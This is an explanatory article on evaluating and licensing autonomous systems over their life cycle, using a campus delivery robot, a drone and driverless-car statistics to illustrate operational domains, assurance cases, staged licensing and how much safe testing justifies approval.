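# Evaluating autonomous systems over their life cycle, as their behaviour and operating conditions broaden

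## Why one evaluation before release is not enough

Evaluating an autonomous system means finding out, through tests, analysis and observation, whether a machine that chooses its own actions performs well and safely enough for a stated use. The usual pattern comes from aircraft, vehicles and weapons. A developer finishes the product, testers test it, an authority approves it, and it enters service in roughly the form that was tested. Autonomous systems fit this pattern badly because their software, the tasks they are used for, the places they operate and sometimes their learned behaviour can change after approval. Evaluation over the life cycle means keeping the evidence about a system current through those changes.

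The vocabulary comes from defence testing, car safety and software engineering, which sometimes use the same word in different senses. An imaginary robot helps to define the terms. It is knee-high, has six wheels and delivers parcels along the footpaths of a university campus.

### The terms

An *autonomous system* chooses its own actions towards a goal without continuous human control. The robot is autonomous because it chooses its route and when to cross a road. The US Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015), a research plan for testing autonomy, describes automation as narrower than autonomy, limited to predetermined responses to well-defined tasks. The robot's parcel hatch is automated in this sense because it opens when somebody types the right code.

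An *adaptive system* can change its response to the same input over time, through learning or updates. For example, a robot is adaptive if it waits at a puddle in March but drives through an identical one in May because it has learned that the puddles there are shallow. Responses can also vary without adaptation. Sensor noise can make a robot brake for a shadow on one run and drive over it on the next, even if it has learned nothing. Engineers call such a system nondeterministic.

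*Verification* compares a system with its specification, and *validation* compares it with the need it is supposed to meet. The department summarises these as "Did you build the system correctly?" and "Is it the right solution to the problem?" If the specification requires the robot to stop within one metre from 6 km/h, testers can verify that with a tape measure. The same robot may still fail validation, for instance because it tends to wait on the dropped kerb that wheelchair users need.

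*Developmental testing* happens while engineers are still building the system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes live developmental testing on a closed track, where the test team plans and controls everything the system meets, such as a dummy on a rail that slides into the robot's path. *Operational testing* is done with realistic users in realistic conditions, before or after fielding. In the robot's operational test, the campus mail room's staff run it for a week in term time, among students who have received no instructions.

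Three further terms describe where a system works. The *operating envelope* is the set of tasks and conditions in which it has permission to operate, such as carrying parcels under ten kilograms on the main campus on dry days. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the written list of conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, that a driving system's makers designed it to handle. The two can differ, since the robot's makers may have designed it for rain while the university, for now, permits it out only when the paths are dry. The *target operational domain* (TOD) is the set of conditions the robot will meet in one deployment and how often each occurs, such as wet paths at one crossing in twenty and a crowd of students at ten to the hour.

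An operational design domain (ODD) can be defined quite exactly. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle that may run only on motorways, with no pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h. It turns each restriction into a statement about one attribute of the surroundings: road type = motorway, pedestrian present = false, speed < 60 km/h. The vehicle is inside its ODD whenever all the statements are true. The translation matters even in this small example, because the original wording allows exactly 60 km/h and the formula does not. On this account, an ODD belongs to one particular vehicle and changes whenever the vehicle's sensors or design change.

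Not everyone uses the term "ODD" this way. In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins collected six competing definitions, one of which covers everything a vehicle can be exposed to on the road. A reader who meets the claim that a system "stays within its ODD" should therefore check which conditions that ODD lists.

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. The robot's top claim might be that it is acceptably safe on the campus footpaths in daylight. Smaller claims support that one (it detects pedestrians, it stops in time, a remote operator can halt it), and a test report or an analysis supports each of them. The Department of Defense also recommends recording "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might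 be false, and the answers to them. This structure is most useful when something changes. For example, new camera software puts the claim about detecting pedestrians in doubt, but the tests of the radio link to the remote operator may still be valid.

### How a result goes out of date

Osborne and Hawkins start from the principle that engineers can demonstrate safety only within a defined context. For an autonomous system, they divide that context into the surroundings, the system's capabilities, and the scenarios it will go through in doing its job. If any one of these changes, engineers must reassess the others. Osborne and Hawkins are writing about the design process, where the changes are choices of sensor or architecture, but the same reasoning applies after release.

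The most familiar change is a new version from the developer. Suppose that in October the robot's makers release vision software that recognises cyclists better. Testers ran the spring trials on the old software. They can rerun those trials on the new version, which is called regression testing, to learn whether what used to work still works. They will learn much less about faults the update introduced in situations the old tests didn't cover. Frequent updates make this worse, and the Department of Defense expects some systems to be updated weekly or even daily. If a full evaluation takes four weeks and the developer releases a version every week, version five will already be in use when the report on version one arrives.

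A system that learns in use can change its behaviour without a new release or version number to mark the change. The department's guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and afterwards avoids brown surfaces, a change that observers might barely notice. If the campus robot learned the same habit, it would leave the footpath for the road in November, when brown leaves cover the path. A test result for such a system describes only how it behaved at the time of the test. The department notes that this kind of learning is not yet widespread in autonomous systems.

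A system's tasks or surroundings can broaden while the machine stays the same. Armed forces routinely extend the use of their equipment this way. The GBU-12 laser-guided bomb was a weapon for static targets such as buildings until its human operators needed to hit moving vehicles and developed techniques for doing so. But an autonomous ground vehicle built for American roads and sent to the United Kingdom has to adapt by itself to traffic on the opposite side of the road, and someone has to test whether it can.

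An extension can invalidate an evaluation result even when every new condition lies inside the ODD. Suppose the robot fails at one road crossing in 10,000 when the surface is dry and at one in 500 when it is wet. On the first campus, 5 per cent of crossings are wet, so the failure rate is 1.95 in 10,000. The university sends an identical robot to a second campus in a rainier town, where 40 per cent of crossings are wet. The failure rate there is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 8.6 in 10,000, more than four times as high. The first campus's figure is wrong for the second because the TOD has changed, even though the software is the same and the ODD included rain from the start.

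Surroundings also change without anyone planning it, as when builders close a path or electric scooters become popular. The owner may not see this as an extension of the robot's operating conditions, which is one reason to test after deployment. Changes to the system and its conditions also tend to happen together. For example, a developer adds a night camera so that it can sell night deliveries. If the robot then hits a bollard on its first night of deliveries, the fault may lie in the new software, the darkness, or a combination of the two, and the developer cannot tell which from the earlier daytime results.

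### Counting the combinations

Even if the robot never changed and never left its first campus, one evaluation before release would still leave most of its possible situations untested, because there are too many to cover.

If ten conditions might affect the robot and each has only four levels, there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations. Light, for example, might be day, dusk, lit night or unlit night, and the surface might be dry, wet, leafy or icy. At ten minutes a run, one robot working day and night would need about twenty years to try each combination once. Ten is not a high estimate, because the guidebook lists ten factors for weather alone, from temperature and humidity to sun angle and visibility, before counting terrain, clutter or other people.

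| Conditions with four levels each | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,048,576 (about a million) |
| 15 | 1,073,741,824 (about a billion) |
| 20 | 1,099,511,627,776 (about a trillion) |

The Department of Defense puts the number of situations an autonomous system could meet at billions to trillions, which corresponds to fifteen to twenty such conditions. Timing and other actors multiply this number further. For example, a cyclist who can appear at any of twenty moments makes it twenty times larger. The order of situations also matters, because what happened at the last crossing may affect what the robot does at the next one. Ten conditions give a million situations, and therefore a trillion ordered pairs.

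Products such as cars go on sale without being tested under every combination of conditions. Engineers can instead use design of experiments, a set of statistical methods for choosing a small number of informative tests. Suppose the aim is only to test each level of every condition at least once with each level of every other condition. Ten conditions with four levels each form 45 pairs of conditions, and each pair has 16 pairings of levels, which makes 720 pairings in all. A single run covers 45 of them, so at least 16 runs are needed. In practice, a few dozen runs are enough, and a team can complete them in a week, whereas testing every combination would take about a million runs.

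The reply is right about test planning, and the department's own rules require statistical methods of this kind. But these methods cannot provide assurance about the untested combinations. In an ordinary car, a human driver deals with those. For a mechanical brake, an engineer can use physics to interpolate between two measured points. A learned vision component may have no physical model that predicts its output between tested points, and a failure may need four or five conditions to coincide (low sun, wet leaves, a child in a brown coat) when the plan guaranteed testing only of pairs.

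Simulation is the other response to this arithmetic. The guidebook discusses running autonomy software faster than real time through trillions of simulated scenarios. But methods that cover so many situations have to rely on simplifying assumptions that make them less accurate, while the most accurate tests are slow, expensive and few. The department recommends alternating between simulated and live tests. Testers run large batches in simulation, set aside the conditions where the system clearly succeeds or fails, and use live runs for those where the outcome is uncertain. When live and simulated results disagree, they correct the model and repeat the batch.

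This is a sensible way to spend a test budget, and it makes the sample tested before release much better than a random one, but it still leaves some cases untested. The department concedes that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that many of the most serious failures are very rare, so a test programme of ordinary size will probably miss some of them.

### The 2015 strategy

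The US defence establishment faced this difficulty well before the present generation of AI. The Air Force reported in 2010 that only relatively low levels of autonomy could be certified because suitable verification and validation methods were lacking. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, found that the autonomous technology then in the field had bypassed formal testing because of the pressing demands of recent wars. The department set out four lasting challenges in its 2015 strategy.

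- **State-space explosion.** This is the counting problem. The number of situations grows exponentially with the number of conditions, and a learning or nondeterministic system adds several possible outcomes to each situation.
- **Unpredictable environments.** Other actors respond to the system, and the system responds to them. A pedestrian sees the robot hesitate and steps out, the robot stops, the pedestrian stops too. Testers cannot list such exchanges in advance as they can list kinds of weather.
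- **Emergent behaviour.** Interactions can have consequences that no component has alone. Five robots that each give way correctly may block a gate for ten minutes, although every one of them passed its own test.
- **Human-machine communication.** Operators must understand what the system is doing and take over at the right moment. Earlier certification could do without much trust, the department reasoned, because testers exercised all the expected uses beforehand. Once they cannot, it becomes a question in its own right how operators come to rely on the system to the right degree.

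The strategy's most relevant goal for the life cycle is cumulative evidence. People normally order tests to inform a particular decision, and the results are then hard to reuse. The department found that existing arguments for safety and security were mostly manual and subjective, and often not reusable. It wanted methods to record, combine and reuse results from requirements and early models, through simulation, to tests on an open range, with standard data formats and performance measures. Each stage would then leave fewer factors for the next to examine.

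For the delivery robot, that means storing the results of the brake bench test, the simulated crossings and the closed-track runs, along with the software version and conditions for each. During the mail room's trial week, the testers then don't need to measure stopping distances on dry tarmac again and can use the time to see what the robot does in a crowd.

The strategy kept the traditional developmental and operational tests at the end, but as a final verification of the whole body of evidence. Most testing would take place before the completed system reached a test range. The strategy left largely open how to do this. It is a plan for research spending, and it describes the recording and reuse of results as an "elusive and technically challenging problem". It is good evidence of what experienced testers thought was missing in 2015, but it cannot show that accumulating evidence works as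 they hoped. The hard part, deciding when an old result still applies to a changed system, was still unsolved.

### Testing as a continuum

The 2015 strategy mainly moved work earlier. In its guidebook of September 2025, the Department of Defense extends the work both earlier and later, and asks for "developmental Test and Evaluation as a Continuum". Previously, testing had separate stages, from early research through the contractor's tests to developmental and operational testing, and each stage fed a milestone decision. Under the new approach, testers supply information throughout, from the first prototypes to operation and maintenance. One reason the department gives is that traditional acquisition assumed a system would stay static after deployment and need no further testing.

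"Continuum" here means testing at every stage of a system's life, at a pace that matches its changes, and in support of the next decision. The campus robot's spring trials, October regression tests and winter service records would all go into one body of evidence. When the university considers night deliveries, it consults that evidence and commissions only the missing tests. Permission can then be extended one task or condition at a time.

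The guidebook still lists a "final evaluation" among the outcomes of operational and mission-based testing, to confirm that the system is effective and suitable in a realistic mission. Somebody still has to decide whether to field the system, and that decision needs a date and a body of results. But testers can no longer assume that their job ends there, because no test result establishes that the system will remain effective and suitable for the rest of its life. The guidebook is advice and describes itself as "not a directive", so individual programmes may differ in how far they follow it.

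### What it costs

One objection to continuous testing is that test organisations are short of the people, ranges and data it constantly needs. The Department of Defense largely agrees. Many of its testers have no training in autonomy, and many of its autonomy specialists have none in defence testing. Its test infrastructure was built for older kinds of system and lacks the automated tools, computing power and storage that the new work requires. The few facilities for testing autonomy were mostly developed for single projects, which risks duplication.

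Evaluators also struggle to get the data they need. Labelling data by hand is slow and requires specialists, and vendors may declare key data proprietary and refuse to show it to independent government testers. Information on how adversaries would behave in a future war is unavailable, and adversaries work to conceal it.

Continuous evaluation has problems of its own. Adequate contracts and long-term support can be difficult to arrange, current policy does not always support the method, and it can become harder as systems grow. The department assumes that contractor tests, government tests and operator training can merge efficiently, but acknowledges that this "may be optimistic". Field testing can also disrupt the operations it is supposed to help. Independent testers must balance speed against quality, reporting soon enough to be useful without lowering their standards.

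However, the guidebook states that the benefits of an end-to-end process are likely to greatly offset its costs, through fewer late repairs and failures. That is plausible, since a flaw in the robot's vision software is cheaper to fix in simulation than after a recall from twelve campuses. But the guidebook makes this claim in a note and gives no figures. The timing is also awkward, because an organisation pays for staff and computing first, and the savings come later from failures that never happen. The department also warns that overly burdensome testing can delay useful changes. If approval of a safety fix takes six months, the robot runs the unsafe version in the meantime.

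Keeping safety-critical code separate from the rest can reduce the testing needed after a small change. If the robot's braking software is separate from the screen that greets customers, changing the greeting does not require new braking trials. The guidebook recommends this approach and says that most software changes should then not need extensive testing. However, the system must be modular from the start, and elsewhere the guidebook cautions that modular designs can hide dependencies between components, so that one failure sets off others and engineers struggle to trace the cause. A smaller test is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the components are separate, and an update can change whether they are.

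## Granting permission one task and one condition at a time

If testing continues throughout a system's life, permission to use the system can be widened as evidence accumulates. A university might let its delivery robot carry light parcels on dry days, then in rain, and a term later in the dark. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) developed this idea into a detailed proposal at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. Their paper, *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, calls the approach evidence-based licensure and models it on the driving licence.

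### What a licence rests on

An ordinary driving licence covers only some vehicles and purposes on public roads. Motorcycles and buses need separate licences, and the holder may not run a commercial limousine service. The authority relies on evidence such as the applicant's age, a driving course and a road test, none of which proves that the applicant will never crash. Under the 2016 proposal, an authority would likewise license a particular autonomous system for specified missions, surroundings and concept of operations (who commands the system, and how). The licensee will often be a team of people and machines. A campus robot licensed to cross roads while a remote operator watches would need another licence to cross them unwatched.

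Each licence rests on several "dependability cases", which are assurance cases that may concern security, reliability or success at the task as well as safety. Each case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. For the robot, the claim might be that it stops before hitting an adult standing in its path on a dry footpath in daylight. The evidence is a brake test, in which it stopped within 1 metre from 6 km/h, and a camera test, in which it detected adults at 3 metres or more. The argument is that the robot travels 0.5 metres in the 0.3 seconds its software takes to react and up to 1 metre while braking, so it stops within 1.5 metres, which is half the minimum distance at which it detected adults. Writing the argument down also reveals the limits of the licence. Testers measured the brakes on dry tarmac and the camera in daylight, so this case cannot justify licensing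 the robot for rain or darkness.

Besides test results, Tate and colleagues accept as evidence mathematical proofs about the software, earlier certificates for related claims, and the system's record in similar surroundings. In a companion volume, they add the history of repairs. The developers probably understand their system if each fix cures the intended fault without introducing new ones, and probably don't if successive fixes fail. Tate and colleagues also rank a sensible response to an unforeseen situation well above success in a planned one. However, testers cannot produce many unforeseen situations on demand, and one good response to, for example, a fallen tree is a very small sample.

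### Scoring behaviour with normative oracles

In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether a program has passed a test. The 2016 proposal relies on *normative oracles*, which check observed behaviour against an outside standard of good behaviour. Such an oracle has a standard, a method of comparison and a way of expressing the result, which Tate and colleagues loosely call "the answer key," "the grader," and "the score". For the robot that tends to wait on the dropped kerb, the standard might be to wait at least one metre away. The grader would be a program that compares the robot's position log with a campus map, and the score would be the number of seconds per day that the robot spends too close.

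An oracle can score a system's behaviour without identifying the best action. For example, it is easy to tell that a vehicle got stuck on rough ground, even if choosing a good route would have been difficult. Oracles can therefore score behaviour in situations the designers never listed. They can also examine a system's internal state. The numerical weights in a learning algorithm should settle as it learns, so an oracle can lower the system's score if they keep swinging, even while its choices still look reasonable. For a system that learns in service, this might be a reason to bring its next recertification forward.

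Developers sometimes build an oracle into the product as part of a runtime monitor, which then needs its own oracle. Tate and colleagues give the example of a bug in the Boeing 787's ADS-B equipment, which broadcasts the aircraft's position. A check for misaligned data packets became part of the routine that handled them, but nobody set a standard for the routine or watched its performance in testing, so the developers did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the equipment took to recover.

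The oracles belong to a test framework with three elements:

- The **normative model** is the whole collection of oracles, as executable code where possible. It scores behaviour and ideally also specifies what a good system would do. It does not simulate the machine or its surroundings.
- The **embedded software testbed** runs the system's real code in a virtual or partly emulated environment, with simulated commanders, bystanders and adversaries.
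- The **physical system** runs the same code in the real world.

Suppose the robot's makers have written a new route planner but not yet the software that detects pedestrians. In the testbed, the normative model can stand in for the missing software and supply ideal detections, so that testers can assess the planner by itself. Later the real detection software replaces the stand-in. If the scores fall, the fault lies in the detections or in the planner's handling of imperfect ones. Finally the robot drives on a closed track, where the same oracles score it again so that the results are comparable. But the oracles and the testbed can be wrong too, and Tate and colleagues expect debugging them to take serious effort. Theirs was a proposal in 2016, and they said it needed more detailed work before it could be put into practice.

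### The drone in wind and among obstacles

Tate and colleagues illustrate staged licensing with a reconnaissance drone that plans its own flight path to a target. During development, weather proves to be its main difficulty. High wind pushes the drone off its path and degrades its estimates of its own speed, and these errors matter most near trees, buildings and power lines. The first licence therefore covers light wind over flat terrain. The next licences each cover either heavier wind or obstructed terrain, "but not both", and the last covers general operation.

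The two extensions are kept apart because success at each does not show that the drone can safely combine them. Suppose the drone plans to pass every obstacle at a distance of 4 metres. Its sideways error is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 metre in light wind and 2.5 metres in heavier wind. It hits the obstacle if it strays more than 4 metres towards it, which is 4 standard deviations in light wind but only 1.6 in heavier wind. The chances of a collision per pass are as follows.

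| | Flat ground | Passing an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Light wind | 0 | 0.00003 |
| Heavier wind | 0 | 0.055 |

Heavier wind adds no collisions over flat ground, and obstacles add 3 in 100,000 in light wind. Someone who simply added the two effects would expect 3 collisions in 100,000 passes with both. The actual figure is one in eighteen. Statisticians call the discrepancy an interaction:

interaction = p(both) − p(wind only) − p(obstacles only) + p(neither) = 0.055 − 0 − 0.00003 + 0 ≈ 0.055

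More flights of the same two kinds would not reveal this. A drone can fly ten thousand times over an empty field in a strong wind without a collision, however badly it steers, because there is nothing to hit.

A tester who recorded the sideways error as well as the collisions would do much better. The field flights give a standard deviation of 2.5 metres and the planner's settings give a clearance of 4 metres, so the tester could calculate the danger before anyone flies near a building. This is a good reason to require an argument and oracles for intermediate quantities, instead of counting passes and failures. The calculation probably still underestimates the danger, because buildings create gusts and can block satellite signals, so the error near them may be larger than it was over the field. If the standard deviation rises to 3.5 metres, the drone hits one obstacle in eight. Testers can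 therefore use the separate evidence to detect a danger in the combination, but not to establish that the combination is safe.

The intermediate licences are useful in their own right. A surveillance drone that will eventually fly day and night in all weathers might first get a licence for daytime imaging in fair weather and low wind. If that is useful enough, the drone can enter limited use, and its flights provide evidence for wider licences. The next section covers the statistical question of how many uneventful flights each step needs.

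### Testing the corner

Aircraft testers have long worked outwards from safe conditions. *Hands, Mind, and Heart*, an Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA) guide for people who build their own aeroplanes, describes "expanding the flight envelope" as working up gradually to the limits they hope to establish. A particular danger is flutter, a vibration of the wings or tail that draws energy from the airflow and can destroy them. *Test Plan/Card Creation and Approval*, from the Society of Experimental Test Pilots (SETP), describes one manufacturer's procedures, in which early flights follow a rigid mix of flutter, stability, engine and systems tests, and planners have more freedom later.

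NASA's quiet supersonic research aircraft, the X-59, is a current example. It made fifteen flights below the speed of sound, reaching Mach 0.95 at 43,000 feet (Tech Times, *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban*, 2026). It first flew supersonic on 5 June 2026 (Hatfield, *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*, 2026), and one week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet (Aviation Week, *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 'Mission Conditions'*, 2026). In October NASA was still flying the aircraft at a range of speeds and altitudes, and its display showed Mach 1.53 on one occasion (NASA, 2026).

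Kitplanes' *Phase I Done Right*, on the test period for amateur-built aircraft, explains that builders must attest to having tested every edge of the envelope "and out into the corners", where limits combine. They also record the weight and centre of gravity at which they obtained certain speeds, because an aeroplane can behave differently with luggage in the back. Kitplanes' *The Envelope, Please* advises builders to test at least somewhat beyond the limits they will use with passengers.

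The drone's general licence needs these corner tests. Tate and colleagues give the order of the licences but don't specify the tests between them. The cause of the interaction suggests a plan. If the proposed limits are a wind of 12 metres per second and a clearance of 4 metres, testers can approach that corner from both of the existing licences. They raise the wind in small steps while the drone flies among obstacles, and they bring the obstacles closer, from 20 metres to 10 and then to 4, while it flies in full wind. At each step they compare the measured error with the prediction, and they stop if the error uses up, say, half of the clearance. After testing the corner itself, they make a few runs outside it, perhaps at 14 metres per second and 3 metres, with no people nearby.

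In the first of these runs, the drone can fly over an empty field in a real wind while the testbed inserts virtual buildings into its map, so that a collision does no damage. The last runs need real buildings because virtual ones don't create gusts.

Testers should also check what happens when conditions change in flight. Under the "not both" licences, a drone flying among buildings in light wind can end up outside its permitted conditions when the wind rises. It has to detect this and have a safe response, such as landing or climbing above the rooftops. Real systems have many more than two such limits, and the Department of Defense calls it a significant challenge to define a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it during operation.

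Aircraft flutter usually gives some warning, because engineers can measure how quickly vibrations die away at each speed and see the trend before the dangerous speed arrives. Learned software may fail without any such trend, which limits the comparison with aircraft. The companion volume from Tate and colleagues calls a system "cohesive" if its performance stays fairly stable over a continuous range of temperatures or wind speeds, for example. The opposite is a system that works 90 per cent of the time and fails otherwise for no apparent reason. Testers can learn a lot about the middle of a cohesive system's envelope from edge and corner tests, but rather little about the middle of the other kind's. Testers of learned systems should therefore sample the middle as well, and treat an unexplained failure there as a reason to doubt the whole envelope.

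### Certifying tasks and reducing human control

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook describes *task-based certification*, which is similar to the licence. Testers assess whether the system can carry out a mission-essential task in its intended environment, instead of checking each requirement separately. They break the task into subtasks, build realistic scenarios with some unexpected events, and measure things like accuracy, time and safety. A system can get a certificate for a few tasks and earn others later, much as human operators do in training. For the campus robot, one task might be delivering a parcel across the main road, with subtasks such as finding the crossing and judging a gap in the traffic.

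This approach identifies a robot that meets every written requirement but still fails to deliver parcels. But permission should not be defined by task alone, because crossing the road at noon in June and at five o'clock in December is the same task under different conditions. The certificate must therefore also list conditions, as the 2016 licence did. The guidebook's advice on mission testing is to assess each threat separately, as well as the joint effect of several threats and the interactions among them.

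Permission for ships can also vary by the amount of human control. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, use a scale from level 0, a traditional crewed vessel, to level 5, full autonomy. They recommend a "crawl, walk, run" strategy, in which vessels begin at low levels of autonomy, in well-defined conditions and with strong outside safeguards, and operators relax these constraints as evidence accumulates. The standard of evidence must rise with each step, because each removes some human protection. If a supervisor catches nine out of ten dangerous decisions, removing the supervisor makes dangerous outcomes ten times as frequent, so the software must become ten times safer to compensate.

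Reducing supervision also extends a system's permission, and it can interact with other extensions. A ship may do well in a crowded strait with a supervisor and on the open ocean without one, but still be unsafe in the strait unsupervised. Barker and colleagues expect ships to move between levels of control even during a single voyage, so a ship's permission would have to state which level of control applies where.

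Barker and colleagues also doubt that every system can progress through all the stages. Drawing on a 2024 technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, they divide AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards suffice for class 1, such as fixed rule-based systems. Class 2, which includes many learned perception modules, needs additional methods. For class 3, such as a controller that keeps learning at sea, no known method reduces the risk to an acceptable level. They advise against using class 3 technology alone for safety functions. Developers can restrict its operating envelope so that it does not learn in service, have a simpler system check its decisions, or provide a safe fallback. On this view, developers must be able to assure the technology itself, even if it has a good record at sea.

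### When the requirements change

A licence depends on its claims, and the claims depend on the requirements. Suppose the university decides that its robot should carry 20 kilograms instead of 10. The robot now takes longer to stop, so the brake test no longer supports the claim about pedestrians. Every licence that relies on that claim lapses, including those for rain and for the second campus, even though the software hasn't changed. Tate and colleagues raise this problem, describing a "double effort" to make the change and then license the changed design again, possibly with different limits.

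They reply that a better theory of how evidence combines would reduce the rework and help engineers choose regression tests, but this depends on future research. Until then, the university can use the links between claims and evidence in its assurance cases to see that it must repeat the braking and battery-range tests, but not the tests of finding the right door.

### Combining licensed parts

A developer would like to license components separately and combine them, to avoid testing the full system after every change. Tate and colleagues show how this can go wrong, using the example of a delivery drone. The drone has a licensed component that works out its position and a licensed route planner that follows major roads and avoids fixed obstacles such as trees and wires. Even if both licences are sound, the drone may hit a car driving along the road, because neither covers moving obstacles.

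A self-driving lorry has a simpler problem. Its positioning software works in many environments and its planner can handle various kinds of terrain, but its drivetrain needs smooth tarmac, so the whole lorry must stay on it. Engineers can catch this by comparing the conditions on each component's licence and keeping only those that all the components share. That method would not protect the drone from the car, because no licence lists the missing condition.

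The companion volume proposes a map of dependencies, which records what each component needs and what it delivers. In its example, a detector finds stop signs with a probability of 99.999 per cent at 50 metres. The next component needs that performance at only 40 metres, and delivers the sign's position with an error below 1 cubic metre. The software that decides to stop can tolerate an error of 2 cubic metres. In both cases, the component delivers more than the next one needs. A program could check this automatically, but only for quantities that someone has written down.

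If ten components each fail in at most 1 per cent of missions, and the system fails only when a component does, the system fails in at most 10 per cent, even if the failures are related. Both assumptions can be wrong. A planner's 1 per cent may come from tests with clean inputs, and the planner may do worse when a real detector makes errors. The system can also fail when every component does its job, as with the drone that hits the car. Tate and colleagues found in 2016 that even the literature on safety, the most advanced part of the field, offered little on how to combine module licences into a system licence. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, another study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, warned that a new module connected to just one component may affect everything downstream. There is still no accepted theory for combining module licences.

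Porter and colleagues suggest relying less on such a theory by putting the complete machine into service but authorising only part of what it can do. They compare this with medical training, in which residents start with less risky work under supervision while senior doctors ask them what they would do in harder cases. An autonomous fighter aircraft might likewise begin with reconnaissance only, while recording "shadow" decisions, such as when it would have made an electronic attack. If evaluators approve of these decisions, the next certificate would allow such attacks, with a human authorising each one.

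This yields evidence about the whole system in real surroundings, which component tests cannot provide. However, the aircraft does not carry out its shadow decisions, so the enemy cannot react to them, and the record contains only the aircraft's first move, not its response to what follows. The design must also include recording equipment from the start, and Porter and colleagues caution that changing one decision process may require regression tests of certified ones that depend on it.

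They also reply to critics, more bluntly, that many autonomous systems are already in the field and that people who reject a test method should propose a better one. This is a fair defence of staged permission as a practice, since the realistic alternative is often broad approval on the same evidence, but it does not justify licensing any particular combination that nobody has tested.

### Who marks the test

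Some scores depend on judgement, and the Department of Defense lists this subjectivity among the limits of task-based certification, especially for tasks with complex decisions. Standards for human operators can provide a baseline, but relevant ones may not exist, and some need experts to interpret them.

According to the companion volume, the difficulty lies in the middle range of behaviour. Low-level oracles check values such as voltages, and high-level ones check outcomes such as collisions. Mid-level oracles judge whether a car drives well, for example whether it hesitates too long at a stop sign or brakes in a way that upsets its passengers. Tate and colleagues consider these oracles both the hardest to write and the most useful for licensing. If the campus robot waits four seconds before crossing a road, one examiner might call the wait prudent and another might call it an obstruction.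 If the pass mark is 90 well-judged crossings out of 100, the choice of examiner could determine whether the robot gets its licence.

The proponents openly accept this, and some of their oracles consist entirely of expert opinion. They argue that a fixed standard, applied from early development into service, at least makes progress visible. Consistency does help show trends, but an examiner who is always too lenient will also produce a steadily improving record. It would be sensible to have two examiners mark the opinion-based items independently and to report their scores separately from the measured ones, so that the licensing authority knows how much rests on opinion.

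Driving examiners use judgement too, and the public accepts their decisions, but examiners have a great deal of experience to draw on. The companion volume describes Maryland's rules, under which new drivers may not carry most passengers under 18 without a supervisor for the first 151 days, and face restrictions between midnight and 5 a.m. An accident or driving offence restarts an 18-month provisional period. These rules developed over many years of watching teenage drivers, and Tate and colleagues say that autonomous systems need similar checkpoints of their own. An examiner who watches a teenager drive for twenty minutes can consider how similar drivers turned out, but nobody has this knowledge about a new robot. However, a tester can run the robot's software through the same crossing ten thousand times in a testbed, varying the cyclist slightly each time.

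## How much safe operation justifies the next step

Under staged licensing, the authority must decide how much safe operation is enough to grant the next licence. Methods for calculating this amount give very different results, mainly because they differ in what an assessor may assume before the first trial.

### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose the university will let the robot cross roads unwatched only if it fails at no more than one crossing in 1,000. Let p be the chance of failure at each crossing, and assume that the crossings are independent, so that one result does not affect the next. The chance of n crossings in a row without a failure is then (1−p)^n. A robot exactly at the limit, with p = 0.001, gets through 100 crossings nine times out of ten, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence. It gets through 2,995 only one time in twenty. Testers can therefore reject a failure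 probability above p, at confidence C, once

(1−p)^n ≤ 1−C, which means n ≥ ln(1−C) / ln(1−p).

For p = 0.001 and C = 95 per cent, the formula gives 2,994.2, so the robot must complete 2,995 crossings without a failure, which takes fifty days at 60 crossings a day. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, the required number of crossings is about 3/p, and a limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many. If the robot fails once, the testers need about 4,740 crossings in total to make the same claim.

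A success rate does not show how many tests it is based on. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, point out that 10 safe landings out of 10 and 200 out of 200 both give a rate of 100 per cent. By the formula above, the 10 landings rule out only failure probabilities above 26 per cent, while the 200 rule out those above 1.5 per cent. Jiang and Yang propose that testers decide after each batch whether to approve the controller, reject it or continue testing.

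The 95 per cent means that a robot worse than the limit would fail the test at least 95 times in 100. It does not mean that a robot that passes is 95 per cent likely to be good. Suppose that 95 of 100 designs are slightly worse than the limit and the other five never fail. Nearly five of the bad designs will pass by luck, along with the five good ones, so about half of the designs that pass will be bad.

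### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, running day and night at an average of 25 mph. By the time of the report, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

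That figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring its death rate to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths, over 8.8 billion miles that the same hundred cars would take 400 years to drive. Less severe harm is far easier to study because it is more common. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and just under four million injury-free miles would be enough to establish, at the same confidence, that a fleet matches that rate.

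A commercial fleet of 3,000 taxis, each driving 250 miles a day, could cover the 275 million miles in about a year. But the public would already be sharing the road with the taxis while they gathered this evidence, so it would come too late to inform the decision to deploy them. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same throughout the year.

### Starting from a partial belief

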